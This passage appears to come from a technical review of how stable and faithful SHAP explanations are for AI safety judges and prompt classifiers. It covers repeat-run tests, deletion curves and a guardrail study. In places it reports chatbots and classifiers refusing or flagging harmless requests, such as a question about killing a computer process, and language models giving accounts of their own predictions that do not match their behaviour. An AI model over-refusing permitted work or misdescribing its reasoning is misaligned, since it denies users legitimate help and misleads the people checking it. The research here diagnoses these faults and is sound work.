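The mean squared error between two runs can be low even when their explanations disagree, because token attributions are tiny. Suppose 200 words share a total of 0.90, an average of 0.0045 each. If two runs gave every word an unrelated random value between 0 and 0.009, the mean squared error would be only about 0.00001. The runs would look nearly identical by this measure, but their lists of top words would have almost nothing in common.

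Rankings were less stable for longer texts on both datasets, and stability had already dropped a lot at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because a single word or short phrase can have a large effect on the label. The explainer has to sample it in enough contexts to measure that effect, and the number of phrases grows quickly with length. If any two words might interact, a 20-word text has 190 pairs to cover and a 300-word text has 44,850.

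These results come from sentiment and entailment classifiers with tokens as units. A non-exhaustive search of arXiv found no repeat-run test of SHAP on a guard model or a prompted safety judge. The closest match is Chen and Guo's check of GPT-5.2's ratings of company risk. Because the model's answers can vary between calls, they measured how many places, on average, each heading's rank moved from its rank in the averaged attributions.

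A risk rating is similar to a severity score, but it isn't a safety verdict. For now, anyone explaining a safety judge has to measure how much the explanations change when repeated. Sentence-level explanations should be more stable than Yang and colleagues' token-level ones because there are far fewer units to rank.

### One prediction, several sets of reasons

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of repeat runs, but it uses tabular data rather than text. It applies SHAP to five types of model on four datasets: two on credit risk, one on income and one on diabetes. Each dataset has 8 to 16 features.

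The researchers used two seeds, one to control the model's training and one to pick the 100 rows of background data that SHAP uses to fill in missing features, much as sampled replacement fills gaps in a text. They changed one seed at a time and compared all ten pairs of five runs. For each pair, they measured the distance between the attributions, the overlap between the top three features, and the overlap between the full rankings, with more weight given to the top.

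The second seed doesn't fully control which coalitions KernelSHAP samples, so it can't always separate the first two sources of change. But on the three datasets with ten features or fewer, KernelSHAP had enough calls to evaluate every coalition, so the changes there should come from the background sample.

Hwang and colleagues also used simulations to decide how large a difference should count as disagreement. For attributions, they simulated pairs of explanations that divide a fixed total at random. For rankings, they made two lightly shuffled copies of the same list and measured the average distance between them. They counted two real runs as disagreeing if they differed by more than the lowest of these simulated levels.

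These levels are only a rough guide, because the researchers chose the amount of shuffling partly to match the disagreement they observed. The level for the top three was also so low that replacing one feature was enough to exceed it. The results below therefore show only how often the top three changed.

For the neural network FT-Transformer, the top three features changed in 24% to 30% of run pairs on three of the datasets and in 49% on the larger credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit. The distance between attributions exceeded its reference level in 0% of pairs, after rounding. As on Yelp, the explanations looked stable when measured by magnitude, even though their main features were changing.

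Even the top-ranked feature differed in 43% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, but in only 4% on German Credit, the smaller dataset.

Explanations were generally less stable when the model's probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 than when it was below 0.1 or above 0.9, but several types of model showed the opposite pattern on Give Me Some Credit. Even confident predictions could have unstable explanations. In one German Credit case, the model gave a 94% probability that an applicant was a bad risk, but no feature made the top three in more than three of the five runs, and loan size ranked anywhere from first to sixth.

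The typical German Credit applicant had three features that each ranked in the top three in at least four runs. Instability can therefore vary widely between predictions, and a good average for the method doesn't show that a particular explanation is stable.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that rankings change easily when attributions are small and close together. The same could happen with a safety judge that is almost certain. If a response contains eight equally threatening sentences, the judge may return 0.99, but each sentence's attribution will be about the same. The top three sentences in each noisy run would then be more or less random, and two runs would have about one of them in common on average.

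On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background sample from 100 rows to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. Someone who uses sampled replacement on text could similarly draw more fills for each gap. Someone who deletes units doesn't have this problem, because deletion needs no fills.

An additional test on heart data was closer in size to a token-level explanation. It had 278 features, comparable to a 300-token response, and a budget of 1,024 coalitions. The top three features changed in 78% to 84% of pairs.

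### Explanations that always repeat

A developer can make any estimator give the same result every time by fixing its random seed. This lets other people reproduce the published numbers, but it doesn't make the numbers more accurate.

Kelodjou and colleagues offer a better solution by changing how KernelSHAP chooses coalitions. They group coalitions into layers, where layer 1 contains those that keep or remove one unit, layer 2 those that keep or remove two, and so on. They trace the instability mainly to the coalitions that KernelSHAP picks at random after completing the first layer or two.

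With 15 features and 1,200 calls, for example, KernelSHAP completes two layers and uses the remaining 960 calls on random coalitions from the other five layers. The ST-SHAP variant also completes layer 3, which leaves only 50 calls for random coalitions. If the budget is exactly enough to complete a layer, no coalitions are chosen at random. For a response of 20 sentences, this happens at 40, 420 and 2,700 calls, not counting the empty and full texts.

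In tests on eight tabular datasets, ST-SHAP gave identical explanations in all 20 runs whenever it used only complete layers. Its linear model fitted the sampled outputs about as well as KernelSHAP's did.

Using layer 1 alone takes very little compute, but the results can be far from the Shapley values. Kelodjou and colleagues compared the two on five datasets. The rankings were often similar, with average Kendall correlations (another measure of rank agreement) between 0.64 and 1, but the sizes of the attributions sometimes weren't similar. In two of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, layer 1 was on average about as accurate as giving every feature the same value.

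This could easily happen with a safety judge. Suppose a 20-sentence response contains three steps of a dangerous recipe, each in its own sentence, and the judge returns 1 if at least two steps are present and 0 otherwise. Any step on its own scores 0, and removing any one step from the full response leaves the score at 1, so layer 1 finds no effect for any sentence. Because the attributions must add up to 1, it gives all 20 sentences 0.05 every time, including the harmless ones. The true Shapley values are 1/3 for each step and 0 for everything else.

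PartitionSHAP also gives repeatable explanations by default, because it builds its tree of spans by a fixed procedure. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, ran it five times on each of 305 documents of 50 to 150 words. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On two detectors with deterministic outputs, PartitionSHAP scored exactly 1. LIME, which samples new edits for each run, scored 0.18 and 0.20.

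The perfect score shows that PartitionSHAP sent the judge the same queries each time. Either tree for the three-sentence example would score 1 on this test, even though the two trees give different attributions, so the score wouldn't help to choose between them.

Amortised models have the same limitation. Once trained, Yang and colleagues' model always gives the same attributions for a given text, so a user with only one trained model would not see that models trained with different seeds disagree. When Yang and colleagues trained the model several times with different seeds, the average correlation between the resulting rankings was only 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI.

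In one of Hwang and colleagues' comparisons, the more repeatable method was much worse at matching the reference explanation, which used all of the training data as background. They replaced the random background rows with 100 representative points from a clustering algorithm, which made the runs much more alike. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the reference in 89% of cases with clustering, compared with 6% with random rows. This isn't purely an estimation error, because changing the background also changes the Shapley values being estimated.

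### Noise, edits and new versions of the judge

Schoenegger and colleagues' third detector, DetectGPT, can score the same document differently each time. PartitionSHAP's agreement on it fell from 1 to 0.08, although the tree and the edits were still fixed. To save time, the researchers had also cut the number of random samples DetectGPT uses per document from 100 to 5, which probably made it noisier. A judge that samples its verdicts could cause the same problem.

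A repeat test on such a judge has to start each run without stored answers. If the second run reuses the first run's answers from a cache like the one *llmSHAP* describes, it will reproduce any chance variation in them.

It's also possible to predict how much the judge's noise will affect the attributions. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) points out that a Shapley value is a weighted sum of payoffs. If the noise in each payoff is independent, the variances add up with squared weights:

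$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_i) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left(\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\right)^2 \left[\mathrm{Var}\,v(T \cup \{i\}) + \mathrm{Var}\,v(T)\right]$$

Squaring the weights makes the largest ones dominate the variance. Suppose a response has ten sentences, the explainer tests all 1,024 coalitions, and the judge is equally noisy on each. About 86% of the variance in a sentence's attribution comes from four texts: the empty text, the full response, the sentence alone, and the response without it.

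There are 22 such texts across all ten sentences. Collecting ten verdicts on each instead of one takes 198 extra calls and cuts the standard error by just over half. Halving it by repeating every coalition equally would take 3,072 extra calls.

Tests that make small edits to the text are harder to interpret. Schoenegger and colleagues made five copies of each document, replacing one random token in each copy with text from a language model, and required the detector to give every copy the same label as the original. They then compared the explanations for the unchanged parts. PartitionSHAP's agreement was 0.90 and 0.81 on the two deterministic detectors, so the edits changed its attributions only moderately.

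On DetectGPT, the agreement was 0.08, the same as for repeat runs without an edit. The detector's own noise could therefore explain the whole result, but someone who had run only the edit test might have blamed PartitionSHAP for being oversensitive. Even with a deterministic judge, the explainer may not be the cause of a lower score, because the edit may have changed how the judge processes the text without changing the label. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their test may underestimate agreement for this reason.

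Retraining can change the explanation even when the training data stay the same. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 language models on each dataset, changing only the seed. They kept models with equivalent accuracy and compared the explanations for texts that all of these models labelled the same way. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which is deterministic, so the differences came from the models. That method requires access to a model's internals, so it can't be used when only the outputs are visible, and SHAP might show more or less variation.

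In one test, the models had to tell sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James". The explanations were almost identical across models. When the researchers replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, each model's explanation of those sentences correlated only about 0.7 with the average explanation.

This matters for "safe" verdicts, because a safe response is often defined by what it lacks. If the finding carries over, explanations of why a judge passed a response will depend more on chance differences in training than explanations of why it blocked one do.

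The type of judge may matter too. The freight study trained each type of model with 20 seeds and compared the top five features. Their average Jaccard similarity was 0.80 and 0.76 for two methods based on decision trees and 0.38 for a simple neural network. Safety judges are neural networks, though much larger ones with far more training.

When an operator updates a judge, the explainer can rerun the coalitions it used for the old version. If the judge is deterministic and the replacement text is the same, any change in the attributions comes from the update. Drawing new coalitions would mix the effect of the update with the estimator's noise.

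### A procedure for repeat runs

This procedure is for a response with too many units to calculate exactly. It takes five runs.

1. Fix the judge's version, the prompt, the units, the removal rule and the budget. Run the explainer with five different seeds. If the judge's verdicts vary, start each run without stored answers.
2. Compare all ten pairs of runs. Report the average number of shared units in the top three, ranked by absolute value, and the average rank correlation.
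3. Average each unit's five attributions. An approximate 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.24 times the standard deviation of the five values.
4. Name a unit as a main reason for the verdict only if it makes the top three in at least four of the five runs. If no unit does, withhold the ranking.
5. Say that one unit matters more than another only if the interval for the difference between their absolute attributions, calculated in the same way, excludes zero.

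The four-in-five rule comes from Hwang and colleagues, who offer it as an illustration and haven't validated it as a safety threshold. It is fairly strict for long responses. If the runs ranked 20 sentences at random, the chance that at least one would pass is only about 4%. With five sentences, each would have a 34% chance of passing, but five sentences have only 32 coalitions, so their SHAP values can be computed exactly.

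Here is an invented example for a 20-sentence response. All the sentences not shown have attributions between −0.04 and 0.04.

| Sentence | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average and interval | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 (0.38 to 0.43) | 5 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 (0.20 to 0.26) | 5 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.10) | 3 |
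| D | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 (0.05 to 0.09) | 2 |

The runs share 2.4 of their top three sentences on average. A and B pass, and the difference between them is 0.17, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.23, so the explainer can report A first and B second. It shouldn't name a third, because C and D both have small positive attributions and the interval for their difference runs from −0.04 to 0.05, which includes zero. C ranked third in run 1 and D ranked third in run 2, so someone who saw only one run would have named a third sentence that depended on which run it was.

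The five runs would take 10,440 calls at KernelSHAP's default budget and cost about $26 at the GPT-4o price used earlier. Their average is also more accurate than any single run.

With sampled orders, one long run can be enough, because it provides standard errors. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) shows how to use these errors to test whether the top few units are correct, either as a set or in order. For two adjacent units in the ranking, the test amounts to dividing the difference between their attributions by the standard error of that difference and looking up a two-sided p-value. If third place has 0.12 and fourth has 0.08, each with an independent standard error of 0.02, the p-value is 0.16, so the top three remain uncertain. Sampling four times as many orders would halve the standard errors and, if the estimates didn't change,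 reduce the p-value to 0.005.

Goldwasser and Hooker's test assumes that the errors in different attributions are independent. They found it somewhat conservative in practice, even for KernelSHAP, where the errors are mildly correlated. However, the test can understate the error when sentences are redundant and the explainer calculates every attribution from the same orders. In the three-sentence example, whichever threat comes first gets most of the credit, so an order that gives one threat more credit gives the other less. The difference between the two threats' credit has a standard deviation of 0.66 per order, compared with the 0.47 that independence would imply. Calculating the difference within each order, and then the standard error of the mean difference, avoids this mistake.

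Goldwasser and Hooker also warn against adding samples until an ordinary test gives a significant result. Each repeated test is another chance for noise to appear significant, so the real error rate is higher than the stated one. They provide a sequential version of the test that allows stopping as soon as the ranking is clear. The simpler option is to choose the number of runs in advance and accept the outcome.

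If the explainer has to withhold a ranking, a larger query budget or larger units of text may make the ranking stable enough to report. If neither does, the leading sentences probably have nearly equal attributions. It is then more useful to tell a reviewer that, for example, eight sentences contributed about equally than to list a top three that would change on the next run.

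## Testing whether the explanation is true of the judge

An explanation can be the same on every run and still be wrong about the judge. In the dangerous-recipe example, the method that used only the first layer of coalitions gave all 20 sentences a value of 0.05 on every run, although only three of them affected the verdict. More runs would not have revealed the mistake. Finding it requires making a prediction, such as "without these three sentences, the verdict will change", and calling the judge to check it.

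### Faithfulness and plausibility

A faithful explanation matches what drives the judge's output, while a plausible one matches what a person would point to. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg, who define a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's internal reasoning. Someone who sees only the judge's outputs cannot observe that reasoning, so faithfulness has to mean that the explanation agrees with how the output changes when the text changes.

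Researchers test plausibility by asking people to mark the words that justify a label and measuring the overlap with the explanation. They test faithfulness by removing the words that the explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the model's score falls. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) used both tests. On BullySent, a dataset that mixes Hindi and English, LIME's top words matched the human ones best, with an F1 score of 0.45. (F1 combines the share of LIME's top words that people also marked with the share of people's marked words that LIME found, and is 1 for a perfect match.) But removing LIME's top words lowered the classifier's confidence only a little.

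An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, and developers often need to see such explanations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied SHAP to a classifier of toxic comments. When the classifier wrongly flagged comments such as a sarcastic remark about "Lady" Hillary looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses", SHAP sometimes highlighted single negative words or political jargon that weren't toxic in context. The paper counts this as a serious weakness of SHAP, but I think the fault is the classifier's. If a single word caused the false alarm, an explanation that highlights that word is correct, and a more sensible-looking one would have hidden the problem.

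Plausibility also depends on whom you ask. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) argues that human annotations can't serve as a gold standard for toxicity, because people understand it differently and often can't express their reasons by selecting words. Plausibility depends on the measure too. In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, two measures of overlap with human highlights correlated at 0.78 with each other, but one of them correlated at only 0.01 with a third measure, which uses the words' scores instead of a fixed set of highlights.

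Annotators in the same study are instructed to rate explanations from 1 to 5 for faithfulness as well as plausibility. They see the text, the highlighted words and the predicted label. From these they can judge whether the highlights make sense, but not whether the model used the highlighted words.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve starts from the full response. The tester removes the units one at a time, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and records the judge's score after each removal. An insertion curve starts from the empty text and adds the units in the same order. If the important units are at the top of the ranking, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early. A good ranking therefore produces a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

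Here are both curves for the three-sentence response, where S1 and S2 are the threats and S3 is the disclaimer. The areas are calculated using straight lines between the points and a horizontal axis from 0 to 1.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Area | Scores during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, S2, S3 | 0.92, 0.70, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02, 0.90, 0.96, 0.92 | 0.78 |
| S1, S3, S2 | 0.92, 0.70, 0.90, 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.02, 0.90, 0.70, 0.92 | 0.69 |
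| S3, S1, S2 | 0.92, 0.96, 0.90, 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.70, 0.92 | 0.40 |

SHAP gives the first ranking, apart from the tie between the two threats. A random ranking would average 0.62 on both curves, so SHAP does clearly better than chance.

The SHAP explanation is right, but a tester who deleted only S1 would think it had named the wrong sentence, because the threats in S1 and S2 are largely redundant. Removing S1 leaves the score at 0.70, still above the blocking threshold of 0.5. Removing S2 as well lowers it to 0.02.

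Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two measures from the ERASER benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, help to recognise this situation. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the tester removes the highlighted units. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only those units. With $R$ for the set of highlighted units:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(N) - v(N \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(N) - v(R)$$

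A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, in this version, a sufficiency near zero or below it.

| Highlighted sentences | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| S1 and S2 | 0.90 | −0.04 |
| S3 | −0.04 | 0.90 |

S1 scores badly on comprehensiveness and very well on sufficiency. This is a sign of redundancy, meaning that S1 is enough to produce the verdict but so is something else in the response. An irrelevant sentence, such as the disclaimer if someone offered it as the reason for the block, would score badly on both.

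Longer responses need more deletions. If eight sentences are equally threatening, removing the top three leaves five, and the score may not change until nearly all eight are gone. Deleting sentences until the verdict flips is therefore better than fixing the number of deletions at one or three.

These tests also don't check whether the attributions have the right size, because a curve depends only on the order of the units. Leave-one-out ranks the three sentences in the same order as SHAP and so gets the same curves, although its values account for less than half of the change in the score.

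A bad curve also doesn't prove that the Shapley values were calculated incorrectly. Even exact values don't predict the judge's score for every edited text, and if the values are estimated, a poor estimate could also cause a bad curve.

For a response of 20 sentences, the tester could delete the one, two, three and five sentences that SHAP ranks highest, and compare each result with a control of 20 random deletions of the same number of sentences and roughly the same number of words. This takes 84 calls to a deterministic judge, compared with 2,088 for KernelSHAP's default budget. Without the control, a fall in the score might only show how the judge reacts to unnatural text.

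### The LEG guardrail study

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, accepted at ACL 2026, compares SHAP with other ways of highlighting words in unsafe prompts. Its model, LEG, has a shared encoder with two outputs, one that labels the whole prompt safe or unsafe and one that labels each word.

The researchers trained a separate classifier on the same DeBERTa encoder as LEG to label prompts only, and ran SHAP on that classifier rather than on LEG. They used SHAP to explain the classifier's probability of "unsafe", token by token. Because DeBERTa splits some words into pieces, they added up the attributions of each word's pieces. They labelled a word unsafe if its total exceeded a threshold, which they tuned on separate development data for the best F1 score.

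These results are for the large models, trained and tested on AEGIS2.0, a dataset of prompts with safety labels. The scores are F1 for unsafe words, as percentages.

| Method | F1 for unsafe words |
|---|---|
| LIME, explaining the prompt classifier | 31.7 |
| SHAP, explaining the prompt classifier | 45.9 |
| A separate model trained only to label words | 69.5 |
| LEG | 79.6 |

SHAP also beat LIME in 16 of the study's 18 comparisons across model sizes and datasets, and LEG beat both every time.

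The reference labels came from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers asked it twice about each prompt, once why the prompt was safe and once why it was unsafe. If it gave the correct label both times, despite the false assumption in one of the questions, they kept the words that appeared in both answers. Otherwise, they gave the prompt no word labels. The F1 scores therefore measure plausibility, with a language model in place of the human annotator.

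The model in the third row of the table has no part in deciding whether a prompt is safe, so its highlights can't explain the prompt classifier's decision. It still scored 24 points higher than SHAP, so the F1 score doesn't measure how well highlights explain why the classifier reached its verdict.

LEG and the word-only model also had an advantage because they were trained on labels that GPT-4o-mini had produced in the same way as the test labels. SHAP used such labels only to set its threshold. One human expert marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each test set. The expert's agreement with GPT-4o-mini was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 on AEGIS2.0 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). LEG's F1 against the expert's labels was 66.1. The study doesn't give a score for SHAP on these prompts.

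The format of the labels can also lower SHAP's score when its explanation is correct. For the prompt "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", the reference words are "hack", "steal", "personal" and "data". Suppose the classifier's output depends strongly on "hack" and "steal" and barely on the other two. A correct explanation would highlight only the verbs, find half of the reference words and get an F1 of 67%.

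A fixed threshold can also miss harmful words when a prompt contains many of them. If three harmful words equally share a total SHAP value of 0.90, each gets 0.30, but if fifteen share it, each gets 0.06. A threshold of 0.10 would find all three words in the first prompt and none of the fifteen in the second.

The study tests faithfulness only for LEG. The researchers masked the words that LEG was most confident were unsafe and had LEG classify the prompts again. On AEGIS2.0, the large model's F1 for unsafe prompts fell from 87.8% to 66.1% with one word masked, 50.3% with two and 37.8% with three. This is good evidence that LEG's verdicts depend on the words it highlights. The evidence would be stronger if the study also reported results for masking random words, since many prompts are short and losing any three words might change the verdict.

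None of the fourteen appendices applies the masking test to SHAP. The paper concludes from the F1 scores that methods like SHAP and LIME are less effective, which is fair if the goal is to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's highlights. A company that wants to show reviewers the alarming words in a prompt would do better with a trained highlighter than with SHAP. But the paper gives no evidence on whether SHAP's words or LEG's words matter more to a given classifier. To find out, someone would have to mask equal numbers of words chosen by SHAP, by LEG and at random, and compare the drops on the same classifier.

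A masking test would be most interesting to try on false alarms. The large prompt classifier trained on AEGIS2.0 flagged 34% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set of harmless prompts with alarming words. The researchers didn't evaluate explanations on XSTest because it has no word labels, but a masking test doesn't need them. If a question about a Python process is flagged and SHAP attributes the flag to "kill", masking that word and calling the classifier again shows whether it was responsible.

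### Tests that reward keeping more words

Deletion tests treat every highlighted word alike, whether its attribution is 0.49 or 0.05. Soft-perturbation tests also take the size of each attribution into account. In the sufficiency version, the tester scales the scores to between 0 and 1 and keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. The explanation does well if the model's output stays close to the original. In the comprehensiveness version, each score is the probability of removing the word, and a larger change in the output is better.

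*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that these tests can reward a method simply for giving words high scores. The study explained Llama 3.1 8B's answers about film reviews. Random scores kept about 80 words per review on average, while four gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21. The random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency, better than the gradient methods' 0.086 to 0.089, because they left more of the review in place.

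Their correction raises each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. They then repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%. On the same reviews, random scores now had the lowest sufficiency of the nine methods. The corrected comprehensiveness test was less convincing, because random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on Llama when averaged over five datasets.

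Huang and Chan didn't test SHAP, and their procedure masks embeddings, which requires access to the model's internals. Someone could run a similar test on a closed judge by deleting words from the text, but raw SHAP values would work poorly as the probabilities of keeping each word. If the values for 150 words add up to 0.90 and none is negative, the test would keep fewer than one word on average. The tester would have to rescale the values, and the result would depend mostly on how they did it.

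Ordinary deletion tests can be unfair in the same way. Removing the top three sentences might take out 45 words, while removing the top three words takes out only 3. The tester should match the amount of text removed before comparing explanations that use different units.

### SHAP and the judge's own reasons

Many judges can give a reason for a verdict, and one could try to check whether the reason is true by comparing it with SHAP values. Two studies from 2025 made this kind of comparison for language models that predicted financial outcomes from tables.

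AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, had three models estimate the probability that a borrower would repay a loan. They also asked each model whether particular features helped or hurt a borrower's chances. The answers often matched the SHAP values. For example, a worse credit grade hurt the borrower's chances according to both the answers and the SHAP values of all three models. A high debt-to-income ratio also hurt the borrower's chances according to all three models' answers, but for Gemma-2-9B, high ratios had positive SHAP values, meaning that they raised the estimated chance of repayment.

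In the second study, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) measured the mismatch by testing four models on bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring professional licences. They asked the models whether each feature's impact was positive, negative or neutral. To get a direction from SHAP, they calculated the correlation between a feature's values and its attributions over 250 cases, and counted correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral.

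| Model | Agreement with SHAP | Agreement when also asked for a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Guessing among three options would give about 33%. The study concludes that the models don't know how they make their predictions. That may be true, but the low agreement could have several other causes.

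The researchers gave the models the name of one feature in a separate prompt and asked what impact it would have on the classification task. They never asked the models to explain a particular prediction. "Positive" could mean that the feature raises the probability of bankruptcy, that it is good for the company, or that it is useful for making the prediction. A model that answered "positive" for profit may have been able to describe its own behaviour correctly but misinterpreted the question. The researchers themselves suggest that associations with words such as "cash" and "profit" shaped the answers.

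The SHAP values are also uncertain. To save calls, the researchers used only four random orders per case and filled in missing features from five representative rows. They acknowledge that other settings could change the attributions. Reducing a feature to one direction loses information too. If very low and very high values both raise the predicted risk, the correlation may be close to zero, and a model that correctly describes either half of the pattern will count as wrong.

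SHAP therefore can't settle which account is right, because the disagreement shows only that the two differ. A direct test of Gemma's statement about the debt ratio would be to raise the ratio in each of the 250 applications, leave everything else alone, and see whether the estimated chance of repayment goes up. If it usually does, the statement is wrong for that change.

A safety judge's stated reason and its SHAP explanation may refer to different things. Suppose a judge flags advice on mixing cleaning products and gives the reason "no warning about toxic fumes". SHAP can't attribute any of the score to a missing warning, so it will divide the score among the sentences that are present and probably highlight the mixing instructions. Both explanations could be right. We can test the judge's reason by adding a warning, and SHAP's explanation by deleting the instructions.

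A stated reason can also be true but incomplete. If the judge in the three-sentence example quotes only S1, the verdict will stay the same when S1 is deleted, but this doesn't mean the judge made the reason up.

Such tests compare the judge's stated reason with its verdicts on edited texts, both of which are outputs. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* accepts the argument that existing tests of free-text explanations measure only this self-consistency, and not faithfulness to the model's internal process. No stronger test is possible when only the judge's outputs are visible. Self-consistency is still worth testing, because it matters to users if a judge cites a threat but gives the same score after every threat is removed.

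### When explanation methods disagree

SHAP can also disagree with other explanation methods. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They mostly meant that the methods differed in the top features, their order or their signs. Nearly all of them thought the sizes of the attributions weren't comparable between methods.

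The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same rank. They compared KernelSHAP, LIME and four gradient methods on several kinds of data. For text, they used a news-topic classifier and looked at the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical article excerpt.

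Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but this overstates the disagreement, because two lists of the same 11 words can have a rank agreement of zero if one is shifted by a single place. The rank correlations over all words, which are more informative, were 0.2 to 0.4 between KernelSHAP and the other methods, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME. On images, where the features were a limited number of regions, KernelSHAP and LIME had a correlation of 0.90.

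Krishna and colleagues used large samples to limit estimation noise, so differences between runs of one method probably don't explain most of the disagreement between methods. The methods measure different things. When leave-one-out gives two redundant threats no credit and SHAP splits the credit between them, neither method is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues more generally that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

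When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, the participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of responses across the survey, participants either relied on arbitrary rules, such as preferring a familiar method, or admitted that they did not know what to do. SHAP's popularity is not evidence that it explains a given verdict correctly.

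Before anyone interprets a conflict between explanations of a safety judge, the methods should use the same version of the judge, payoff, units, removal rule and baseline. If SHAP deletes sentences and LIME deletes words, or one explains log-odds and the other a probability, they measure different things. Any conflict that remains comes from estimation error or from how the methods combine the judge's scores. The choice of method then depends on the decision someone has to make. A chatbot developer who can cut only one sentence needs leave-one-out, while SHAP is better for a reviewer who wants to find every threat.

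A deletion test can settle some of the remaining disputes, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found that such tests also conflict with one another, at least on tabular data. An operator who can choose among several tests could probably find one that favours almost any explanation. An auditor should therefore choose the test, the number of deletions and the random control before seeing the attributions.

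## Explaining a judge's behaviour across many verdicts

An explanation of a single verdict can show that the word "kill" raised the score of a blocked question. A developer who wants to reduce false alarms needs to know whether the same word causes hundreds of them. Pooling attributions from many texts can suggest an answer, although the average may combine quite different behaviours.

### Pooling attributions

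The usual method is to average the absolute value of a feature's attribution across all cases. *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning* (2023) notes that this is the SHAP library's default. It suits tables, where every row has a value for every feature, but any given word is missing from most texts. Suppose "kill" appears in 1% of texts and gets an attribution of 0.50 each time. Its average is 0.005 over all texts and 0.50 over the texts that contain it. Averaging over all texts favours common words, while averaging only over the texts that contain a word can put one that occurred once at the top of the list. It is therefore worth publishing the number of texts behind each average.

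Absolute values also make noise look like importance. If a word has no effect and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, its mean absolute attribution will be about 0.016, however many texts the developer adds. A signed average would shrink towards zero as the developer adds texts, but it can hide real effects when positive and negative attributions cancel out, so it helps to report both. For example, if "not" raises the score by 0.30 in half of the texts and lowers it by 0.30 in the other half, its signed average is zero and its mean absolute attribution is 0.30.

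*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) pooled attributions to find what makes chatbots refuse harmless requests. It ranked features by percentile within each model and compared the top 20. Tokens related to theft or insults ranked highly in several model families, and both Qwen and Gemma models often reacted to "sneak" and "ians". A drawback of pooling by token is that it loses the rest of the word, so "ians" could come from "Christians", "Asians" or "politicians".

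Averaging attributions over different contexts is a more serious problem. "Kill" should raise the score of a threat but not of a question about killing a computer process. Here are invented attributions for two judges tested on the same 40 texts.

| Texts containing "kill" | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 threats | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 30 questions about computer processes | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| All 40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

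Judge A uses the word correctly. With Judge B, the word also raises the scores of harmless questions, but it gets less credit in threats because the other words there are nearly enough for the verdict. The word's overall average is the same for both judges. Splitting the texts by context, or at least into correct flags, false alarms and correct passes, would reveal the difference.

In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) trained six BERT classifiers to detect hate speech or abuse. They then averaged the SHAP values for "women" and for "Muslims" across hateful test sentences. Two of the classifiers had almost the same average for "Muslims", 0.39 and 0.37. Yet one wrongly flagged 78% of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims, while the other wrongly flagged 22% of them.

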